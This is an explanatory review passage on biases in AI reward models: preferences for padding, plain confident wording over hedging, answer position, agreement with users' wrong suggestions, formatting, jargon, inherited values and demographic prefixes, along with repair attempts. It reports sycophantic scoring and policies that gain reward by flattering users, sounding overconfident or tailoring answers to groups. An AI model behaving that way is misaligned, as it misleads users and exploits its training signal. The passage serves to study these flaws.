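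| Allen Institute, Llama | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork, Llama | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 79.3 | 67.5 |

DeBERTa has the highest figure in the second column, but it does no better than chance when the two solutions are about equally long, so its high figure must come from a preference for the longer, padded solution. The same preference would lead DeBERTa to favour the long, wrong apple answer.

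The four newer scorers have the opposite problem and penalize padding. Padding a correct solution lowers the accuracy of the Allen Institute's model to near chance, even though the arithmetic is still correct. These models would tend to rank the two apple answers correctly, but partly because the correct one is shorter. If the long answer were the correct one, the penalty would count against it. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the older preference for long answers. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a scorer without the curation.

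People may reasonably dislike padding too, so in this test length can affect the score, but it should not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

A scorer can penalise padding and still give longer responses higher scores overall. On RewardBench 2 responses, the Spearman correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for DeBERTa, 0.37 for the Allen Institute's model and 0.27 for Skywork's Llama scorer. The correlation is 1 when ranking responses by length and by reward gives the same order, and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

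Part of the explanation is that this correlation mixes responses to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has responses of 50 and 100 words, with scores of 2 and 1, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words, with scores of 6 and 5. The shorter response scores higher both times, yet the rank correlation over all four is 0.6, because the prompt that calls for long answers also gets higher scores. The Allen Institute's model behaves somewhat like this. Its correlation averaged −0.06 when Fein and colleagues measured it separately within each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, with 64 responses per prompt.

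For Skywork's Llama scorer, the average correlation between length and score within prompts was still positive, at 0.13, probably because a longer answer to an open question often contains more useful information. Only the controlled test separates the effect of length from that of content, because padding adds words without adding information.

### Hedging and stated confidence

The hedging test uses short answers to questions from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer has a plain version, such as "The answer is 3", and a hedged version, which begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Fein and colleagues argue that a scorer able to do the task should rank the plain correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer.

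All five scorers penalised hedging too heavily. Hedging the correct answer made it less likely to score above a plain wrong one, by 9.4 percentage points for DeBERTa, 22.6 for the Allen Institute's model and 27.1 for Skywork's Llama scorer. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork scorer ranked the hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. At that rate, if the correct answer were 3, it would score "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 3" below "The answer is 4" about three times in four.

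A reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, since the hedge warns the reader. On the same mathematics questions, however, Skywork's Llama scorer did so in only 0.7% of cases. The Allen Institute's model did better on one collection of general-knowledge questions, scoring the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

The penalty for hedging also did not depend much on how well the scorer could answer the question. On mathematics questions where Skywork's Llama scorer had ranked a wrong option first, it still always scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version.

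A related test adds "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and records which version scores highest. A well-calibrated scorer should give "high" the top score mainly on questions where it can identify the correct answer. The Spearman correlation between the top-scoring label and the scorer's success at identifying the correct answer was 0.35 for Skywork's Llama scorer, 0.27 for the Allen Institute's and practically zero for DeBERTa. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had earlier found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence.

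This preference matters because people rarely check a plain statement. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 participants difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. A scorer that ranks wrong answers stated plainly above correct answers that are hedged therefore favours the errors readers are least likely to catch.

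### Answer position

Fein and colleagues tested for position bias by asking each multiple-choice question four times, with the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn. A scorer without the bias would have the same accuracy each time. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions was 15 to 28 percentage points, depending on the question set. For Skywork's Llama scorer, it was 1 to 8 points.

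A second version lists the options in a sentence, such as "The answer is either 3, 4, 4.5 or 5." On mathematics questions, DeBERTa was 37 points more accurate when the correct option came last. The newer models were more accurate when it came first, Skywork's Llama scorer by 24 points and the Allen Institute's by 18. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the same two models had gaps of only 2 and 3 points. Position may matter more in mathematics because the response gives only a final number, without working the scorer could assess.

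Developers seldom train reward models on multiple-choice questions, but users often list alternatives in a prompt. A policy trained with a reward model that favours the first option could learn to prefer whichever alternative the user mentions first.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues measured one simple form of it by adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is 4" to the user's message and checking whether the scorer now ranked that option first. They used only questions that the scorer had answered correctly without the suggestion. This restriction matters because siding with the user could be sensible when the scorer has no better information.

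The table shows how often, in per cent, each scorer ranked the user's suggestion first. Ideally, the first figure would be 0 and the second 100.

| Scorer | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Allen Institute, Llama | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork, Llama | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43.1 | 84.0 |

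DeBERTa's two figures are almost equal, so its agreement hardly depends on whether the user is right. It drops the correct answer in 40% of cases even when the user supports that answer, which suggests that its original choice was fragile. The Allen Institute's model almost never drops a correct answer that the user supports, but it abandons its correct choice more than half the time when the user suggests a wrong one.

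The averages combine subjects with very different results. Skywork's Llama scorer favoured wrong suggestions in 51% of mathematics questions and 12% of one set of general-knowledge questions. If the apples question ended with "I think the answer is 4", this scorer would be about as likely as not to favour 4, even though it ranks 3 first when the user gives no opinion.

### The style of particular language models

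A scorer might also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. To test this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses by 24 models to real users' prompts, and ten other measurements of each response from a panel of chat models. For each panel model m they calculated

s(m) = log P(y | x) / number of bytes in y

where P(y | x) is the probability that model m assigns to response y after prompt x. They then subtracted the median of s over the other nine models. A positive result means that the response is more typical of model m than of the rest of the panel.

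The correlations between this measure and the reward were weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in size depending on the scorer, but some were larger. All five scorers gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork's Llama scorer gave lower rewards to text typical of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model (−0.21), while DeBERTa gave it higher ones (0.16).

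The scorers did not simply favour their own starting models. Scores from Skywork's larger Qwen3 scorer correlated more with the style of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.17) than with the style of the Qwen3 model it was built on (0.06).

This test gives weaker evidence of bias than the others because it did not hold quality constant. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may earn higher rewards partly because it is better. Fein and colleagues got similar results with different panels and ways of normalising the probabilities, but those checks do not rule this out.

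### Removing a direction from the hidden vector

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the scorers without retraining them. Their three-step method assumes that a feature such as length corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of hidden vectors.

1. Collect the vectors that the score head receives for two groups of responses that differ in the feature, such as padded and concise correct solutions. Subtract the mean of one group from the mean of the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p.
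2. For any new response with vector h, remove the part that lies along p.
3. Apply the original score head to what remains.

As formulas, the last two steps are

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

r′ = W · h′

where W is the score head's row of weights and α sets how much to remove. With α = 1, the new vector has no component along p.

For example, suppose the first number in each vector reflects correctness, the second reflects length, and W = (1, 1). If padded solutions average (3, 5) and concise ones average (3, 1), the difference is (0, 4) and p = (0, 1).

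| | Vector h | Score | Vector h′ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | (3, 1) | 4 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Long wrong answer | (1, 4) | 5 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The long answer scores higher than the short one before the repair and lower after it. If both answers had the same first number, they would tie after the repair, because the method can remove a misleading signal but cannot add information that the vector lacks.

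The repair removed DeBERTa's length preference but left its judgements no better than guessing. On the GSM8K test, its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6% when the correct solutions were padded, and from 49.5% to 45.8% when they were concise. Its score on RewardBench 2 stayed near the 25% expected by chance.

The Allen Institute's model did have information about correctness that it could use. Its accuracy with padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, close to the 81.9% it now reached with concise ones. Skywork's Llama scorer improved only from 67.7% to 69.8%.

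The same treatment worked well for hedging. The average penalty for a hedged correct answer fell from between 9 and 31 points to within 4 points of zero. Results for answer position were mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but the standard deviation for Skywork's Llama scorer did not improve.

Removing everything along a direction can also discard useful information. For the Allen Institute's model, removing half of the component linked to stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and success from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.10.

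Fein and colleagues then used the length repair in best-of-n selection, with 64 solutions to each of 807 new GSM8K questions. Mean accuracy over the five scorers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the others changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, after a correction for length, the repaired versions of four scorers chose better responses than the originals, but the repaired Allen Institute model won only 46.2% of comparisons with its original. The repair takes little compute and is mostly harmless, but a large improvement on a test designed to expose one bias may change little in ordinary use.

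### Why the repair fails for agreement

The same method did not fix agreement with the user. On mathematics questions, it raised the rate at which the Allen Institute's model accepted wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. When this model would have been wrong by itself and the user suggested the correct answer, its acceptance rate fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. On another collection, Skywork's Llama scorer accepted fewer wrong suggestions (down from 30.5% to 17.7%), but also fewer helpful ones (down from 35.9% to 16.0%).

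In the scorers' hidden vectors, agreement with a user who is right is hard to distinguish from agreement with a user who is wrong. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five scorers, where 0.5 is chance. Similar classifiers separated padded from concise solutions with AUCs of 0.84 to 1.00.

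If a direction mixes a bias with something useful, projecting it out removes some of the useful information too. In the two-dimensional example, if p were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the projection would remove some of the information about correctness along with the length. The short answer would then score 0.36 and the long one −0.32, a gap of 0.68 instead of 2, so another bias could more easily reverse their order.

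Biases can also be linked, so a fix for one needs testing for its effect on the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama policy against Skywork's Llama scorer with an added length penalty. As the penalty rose, average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41% and the policy's stated confidence increased. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and the scorer already ranks hedged answers too low.

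### Headings, bold text and other formatting

Formatting can mislead a reward model much as length can. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other has several paragraphs, bold text and a cheerful opening but refers to a made-up "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, scores the false explanation −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. The gap is only 0.016, but best-of-n selection would still return the false explanation.

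The RM-Bench benchmark measures how length and formatting affect a reward model's judgements. It has three versions of each correct and each incorrect response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style on the Hard split. A scorer that relied only on content would do about equally well on all three.

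FsfairX scores 88.4% on Easy and 49.8% on Hard. The problem also occurs in a larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scorer in the same study, which scores 92.8% and 52.4%. The table compares FsfairX with two methods that correct its scores for length.

| Version of FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed deduction for each character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
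| Correction fitted to the relation between length and reward | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

The fitted correction raises the Hard score by 30 points, but it mostly reverses the bias. The scorer now does much better when the correct response is the plainer one, and its overall accuracy is unchanged. Reporting only the Hard score would make this look like a major improvement.

Shinoda and colleagues propose a more targeted method. They find the neurons whose activity is most closely related to length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the question, and fix them at their median values. This reverses the ranking of the two explanations about leaves, but over the whole benchmark FsfairX's Hard score falls slightly, to 49.0%.

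*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the score head instead. This is closely related to projection, because removing a direction from every hidden vector has the same effect on the score as removing it from W. In the two-dimensional example, W would change from (1, 1) to (1, 0). BiasReducer learns separate directions for features such as length and confidence, then picks the ones that most affect the rewards in a new dataset, without needing to know which responses are better. It raised the Hard score of GRM, another scorer built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 50.9% to 63.9%.

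### Jargon and vagueness

A scorer's preference for a feature is a fault only if people do not share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared scorers with human judges on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Because both versions were rewritten, they are less likely to differ in other ways. Three people judged each pair.

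Four reward models of different sizes, two built on Llama and two on Gemma, all trained on Skywork's 2024 data, disagreed with the majority of people in more than half of the answer pairs testing jargon and vagueness. In one jargon pair, the rewrite replaces a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure with a phrase about "hemodynamic homeostasis". In the vagueness pairs, the vague answer makes many broad claims, while the alternative explains a few specific ones.

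The models and people disagreed least about lists. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, the strongest preference of the five features, but people liked the lists too. The models favoured agreeable answers no more than people did. This does not contradict the results of Fein and colleagues, because preferring an agreeable tone is a matter of taste, unlike preferring a wrong answer to a mathematics question.

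Researchers have to name these features before they can test for them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates possible explanations for a scorer's choices and checks them with altered responses. In 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based model, it identified six suspicious patterns, including rewards for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language.

### How the biases get into the training data

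Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of their four scorers' biases in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs those scorers had trained on. When only one response in a pair contained a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. They describe these labels as human preferences, but ArmoRM, an older scorer, had labelled most of Skywork's 2024 pairs, so some of the imbalance may come from its biases.

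Even a slight imbalance in the labels, such as 54.4% in favour of jargon, can become a consistent preference in the scorer. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, if jargon were the only difference between responses, the best-fitting advantage for it would be log(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18. That would rarely decide a comparison between a good answer and a bad one, but when two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon wins every time.

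*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Experiments that alter the data give more direct evidence of cause than these counts. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a strong preference for a particular format.

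Zhou and colleagues traced the hedging problem to the preference data used in post-training, where human annotators were biased against text that expresses uncertainty.

The evidence on agreement with the user is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three human preference datasets endorsed the user's claims. In Anthropic's conversations, which were part of the DeBERTa classifier's training data, the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points, and the rest were tied. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

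Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right, and the datasets differed most where the user was wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Who the annotators are and what they judge may therefore matter as much as any general human preference for agreement. A scorer could also learn to reward agreement from pairs in which the user was right, and then reward it when the user is wrong.

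Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if annotators systematically favour responses that endorse a false belief over ones that correct it, a reward model fitted to their choices gives endorsements a higher average reward.

Changing the training data can weaken these preferences but, like adjusting the scores, risks overcorrecting. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to contain more of an unwanted feature, then trained the scorers further. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement, because the scorers had not favoured those features more than people did before this training.

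Wang and colleagues kept Skywork's pairs but changed each one's weight in training. They estimated how increasing a pair's weight would affect a Gemma scorer's losses on RM-Bench, then chose weights intended to improve its results on the Hard split at the expense of the Easy split. After retraining, the Hard score rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and the Easy score fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 66%. As with the length fix for DeBERTa, the scorer relied less on style but was no better at recognising a correct answer.

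## Values carried over from the base model

Preference data can explain many of a scorer's biases, but the scorer also keeps some of what its base model learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. This helps in mathematics, but on questions of value it can lead two scorers trained on the same choices to rank answers differently.

### Exhaustive token search

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences by giving a reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with each token in its vocabulary as the answer, then sorting the tokens by score. A Llama 3 scorer has about 128,000 tokens and a Gemma 2 scorer about 256,000, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji.

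One study tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, including two that came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", with "wonder" and "hope" also near the top. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, ahead of "LOVE" and "LIFE".

The bottom of the rankings contained slurs, words for violence and fragments of code, but also neutral words for groups of people. The Llama scorer ranked "homosexuals" almost last. Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared the scorers with visitors to a website who choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, the visitors' choices ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the scorers ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that safety training is responsible because words for minorities appear disproportionately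 in rejected responses, but they did not check the training data for this.

The method ranks every one-token answer, and the ranking doesn't depend on which responses a policy happens to produce. However, it leaves out any word that the tokeniser splits, and it suits only questions that one word can answer. A high score for "freedom" doesn't show how the scorer would rank two careful letters of advice about whether to move away from one's family. Christian, Kirk and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The results had similar themes but were often ungrammatical, and this kind of search isn't guaranteed to find the best answer.

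The first study gave only weak evidence that the base model caused the differences. Considered alone, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similar two reward models' rankings were. Most of that 27% could also be explained by the reward models' positions on RewardBench, where three of the four Gemma models ranked above all six Llama models.

### Agency and communion

In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models with 54 questions. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations such as "of all time" in place of "ever". The models scored words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, rather than the whole vocabulary. The two kinds are agency, which covers individual goals (with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family"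 and "friendship").

When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama scorers ranked agency words higher than the Gemma scorers did, and the Gemma scorers ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is evidence that the scorers were not simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap considerably. Even the Llama scorers had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, averaging 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma scorers averaged 5 and 0.

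A second dictionary, based on a theory of moral intuitions, gave less consistent results. On questions about the best thing, Llama scorers ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma scorers ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On questions about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a tendency to score those words higher regardless of the question.

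### The same difference before reward training

If the scorers inherited this difference, their base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues measured the log probability that two small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to each of 82 nouns as an answer to the same questions. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and this reversed, as expected, when the question asked for the worst thing. The pretrained versions, before any chat training, showed the same pattern.

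Christian and colleagues then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward in its own right. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can be reversed to find the reward that would turn one model, π₁, into another, π₂:

r(x, y) = β · (log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Used directly, this formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a stray code fragment a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the difference in log probability is 6.9, although nobody would notice it in the output. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the difference by the token's average probability:

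score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second models. The code fragment now scores about 0.000000003. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.63.

In scores for the change from Gemma 2B to Llama 3B, the token "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" ranked second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion parameters) with a Llama model (1 to 70 billion). The gap mostly grew with model size.

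### Training two base models on the same pairs

The ten released reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the same two small chat models and used identical settings and the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They trained on either Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs or 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another public collection.

With Skywork's data, the gap between the scorers was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 of 9,578 training steps. It narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off without closing. The scorers moved towards each other, with the Gemma scorer coming to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama scorer coming to rank "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

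The source of the preference pairs made little difference, but it took about 100,000 of them to reduce the gap substantially. That figure comes from two small models and one pair of values, so it isn't a general threshold. Training also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. This may preserve more of the base model than fine-tuning all the weights would.

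Two further results show that 100,000 pairs are not always enough:

- A scorer built on Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, favoured communion even more than the Gemma scorer. Its gap did not narrow during training on Skywork's data, and it still differed from both other scorers after training on the largest set.
- The "freedom" and "love" scorers from the first study still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developer had added a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. Nobody has yet trained matching scorers without the penalty to check.

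According to Christian and colleagues, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models, where differences between base models narrowed during RLHF but did not disappear. It is unknown how much of the gap remains in Skywork's newer reward models, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs.

### Prefix bias

Scores can also shift with words that mark a social group. Suppose the short apple answer appears twice, once beginning "I am a woman" and once "I am a man". The arithmetic is the same, so a scorer should not consistently score either version higher. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) call such a consistent difference "prefix bias" in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*.

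Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scorer on answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, using votes to decide which of two answers was better. They then compared copies of the same answer that differed only in the opening sentence.

| Opening of the first copy | Opening of the second copy | First copy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | None | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | None | 93.0% |
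| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |
| "I am hispanic." | "I am white." | 73.4% |

The scorer's preference between identical answers also affected its comparisons of different answers, so it did more than break ties. The scorer originally agreed with the Reddit votes in 79% of pairs. Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse answer lowered agreement by 18 percentage points, and adding it to only the better answer raised agreement by 9.

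Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the preference data. Their design partly separates the effect of the data from that of the base model, because they trained seven base models, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, using several datasets. Before any reward training, they also prompted the base models to choose the better of two responses.

Before training on either dataset, the base models had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5 favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon did the opposite. After training on Reddit data, all the models except the smallest, which was too inaccurate to include, favoured "woman" over "man" and generally favoured "black" over the other racial labels. After training on Anthropic's conversations, the same models usually preferred no prefix, and "white" tended to beat "black". The direction of these preferences changed with the dataset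 and was similar across base models, so the data must be responsible for much of the effect.

The base model may still affect how strong the bias is. On the legal-advice data, the average departure from an even split between gender prefixes ranged from 36 percentage points for Falcon to 48 for Flan-T5, out of a possible 50. The experiment cannot measure how much of the original preference survived training, because the models had to predict "1" or "2" as the next token before training but gave a score afterwards.

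Preference data overrode the base models here but not in the case of freedom and love. This may be because Bradley–Terry training mainly changes features that regularly distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Reddit users often say who they are, and votes may favour some of those comments, whereas few preference pairs require a choice between freedom and love. Neither study tested this explanation.

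To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training pair, added randomly chosen prefixes and left the labels unchanged. A scorer trained on these copies was much less affected by prefixes and remained about as accurate on ordinary pairs. Training with gender prefixes also gave some protection against racial ones. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) also attribute bias to demographic skews in preference data, but they build fairness constraints into the training itself. They report less bias with no loss of quality.

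### Group labels in the prompt

Adding a prefix that states a race or gender to the answer is an artificial test, because chatbots don't normally claim either, but users do mention their own. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed the label in the prompt and kept the response identical. It tested Skywork's second-generation Qwen3 reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, on questions where the label should not matter, such as a request for cooking instructions.

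The scorer gave the same response a higher score under the "white" prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 73.8%. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases. A constant difference would do no harm in reinforcement learning that compares only responses to the same prompt, because it would raise all their scores equally.

The difference also depended on which version of the prompt the response was written for. Responses written for the "male" version scored 0.38 points higher under that version than under the "female" one, while those written for the "female" version scored only 0.09 points higher under the "male" one. Half the gap between these figures, about 0.15 points, is in effect a bonus for tailoring a response to the user's gender. For race, the bonus was about 0.09 points. A policy can therefore raise its reward by giving different groups different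 answers to the same question. When Demir and colleagues trained a policy on these scores, its answers became more helpful overall but also differed more between groups.

The preference is the opposite of the one in the Reddit experiment, but the two tests put the label in different places and used different data. Demir and colleagues tested only one scorer, so their result cannot show whether the preference came from Qwen3 or from Skywork's training pairs.

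### Evidence from DeBERTa

There is less evidence about encoders. All the scorers Christian and colleagues tested are decoders, and DeBERTa-v3 has no next-word probabilities to compare with a scorer's rankings. But Elle (2025) included OpenAssistant's DeBERTa classifier among seven reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*.

One test describes a situation and asks a question that invites a stereotype, such as whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb. Some versions don't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". DeBERTa tended to choose the stereotyped answer, while two OpenAssistant reward models built on Pythia tended to choose "unknown". In another test, DeBERTa was about as likely to prefer an irrelevant sentence as a stereotyped or an anti-stereotyped one, so its choices may reflect poor comprehension as much as any inherited value.

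Elle also compared the scorers' preferences with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Some scorers matched the public more closely than others, but the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was fairly similar across all seven scorers, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the South and people with less formal education. Telling a scorer which group to represent made little difference. The orders could be similar because the base models share web text or because the scorers' preference data overlaps. Elle compared finished models, so it cannot separate these two explanations.

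## Unfamiliar prompts and responses

What a scorer takes from its base model and its preference data may not cover the text it later has to score. Text unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, and a scorer can meet it in three ways:

- **New prompts.** A scorer trained on English chat receives a question in Hindi.
- **New kinds of response.** A scorer trained on ordinary prose has to compare tables or computer programs.
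- **A changed policy.** Annotators compared responses from an early version of a chatbot, and the scorer now has to rank those of a later version, whose strengths and mistakes are different.

Developers cannot entirely avoid unfamiliar responses, because training a policy against the reward model's score changes the policy's responses. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback's responses was much less accurate on the Pythia policy's responses.

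Most other tests alter existing prompts or responses, so that researchers know in advance which response ought to win.

### Translated summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested OpenAssistant's DeBERTa classifier. The classifier is now old, but the study is still worth describing because it changed prompts and responses separately. The researchers took pairs of summaries from an OpenAI dataset that the classifier was trained on, and used a translation program to translate the source texts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. The table gives averages over the three languages.

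| Source text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the gap between a scorer's confidence and how often it is right. Its confidence in a comparison is the Bradley–Terry probability of the response it scores higher. If the two apple answers score 1.2 and 0.4, for example, the confidence is 69%. Researchers sort the comparisons into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

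ECE = sum over groups of (share of comparisons in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Here is an invented example with 100 comparisons.

| Average confidence | Comparisons | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 points |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points | 4.5 points |
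| All | 100 | 64 | 64% | | 9 points |

A scorer can have a low ECE without being useful. If it gave the two responses in every pair nearly equal scores, with the higher score going to one at random, it would have a confidence of about 50% and be right about 50% of the time, so its ECE would be close to zero.

When a scorer is overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If this was true of DeBERTa, its average confidence was about 87% in English, 86% with translated summaries and 81% with translated source texts. Translating the summaries would then have lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points but its confidence by only about one point.

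Translated source texts did much less harm, probably partly because the classifier relied little on the source text. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the source text with random words, accuracy fell less than they expected. Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without the text it summarises, so the classifier's choices probably depended largely on how the summaries were written.

### Random words

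LeVine and colleagues also controlled how unfamiliar a text was by corrupting English texts to varying degrees. A program went through each text word by word and, with a set probability, deleted the word, replaced it or inserted a random one. At a probability of 25%, the end of one sentence became "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not".

With lightly damaged summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the scorer became more overconfident. Confidence also fell when the damage was heavy, and calibration was then better than for the original English, because confidence had dropped to match accuracy and not because the scorer chose any better. The results for translated text resembled those for about 15% damage, which is in the overconfident range. Slightly unusual text may therefore be more of a problem in practice than gibberish, because the gap between the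 scores gives little warning of an error.

### Whether the labels still hold

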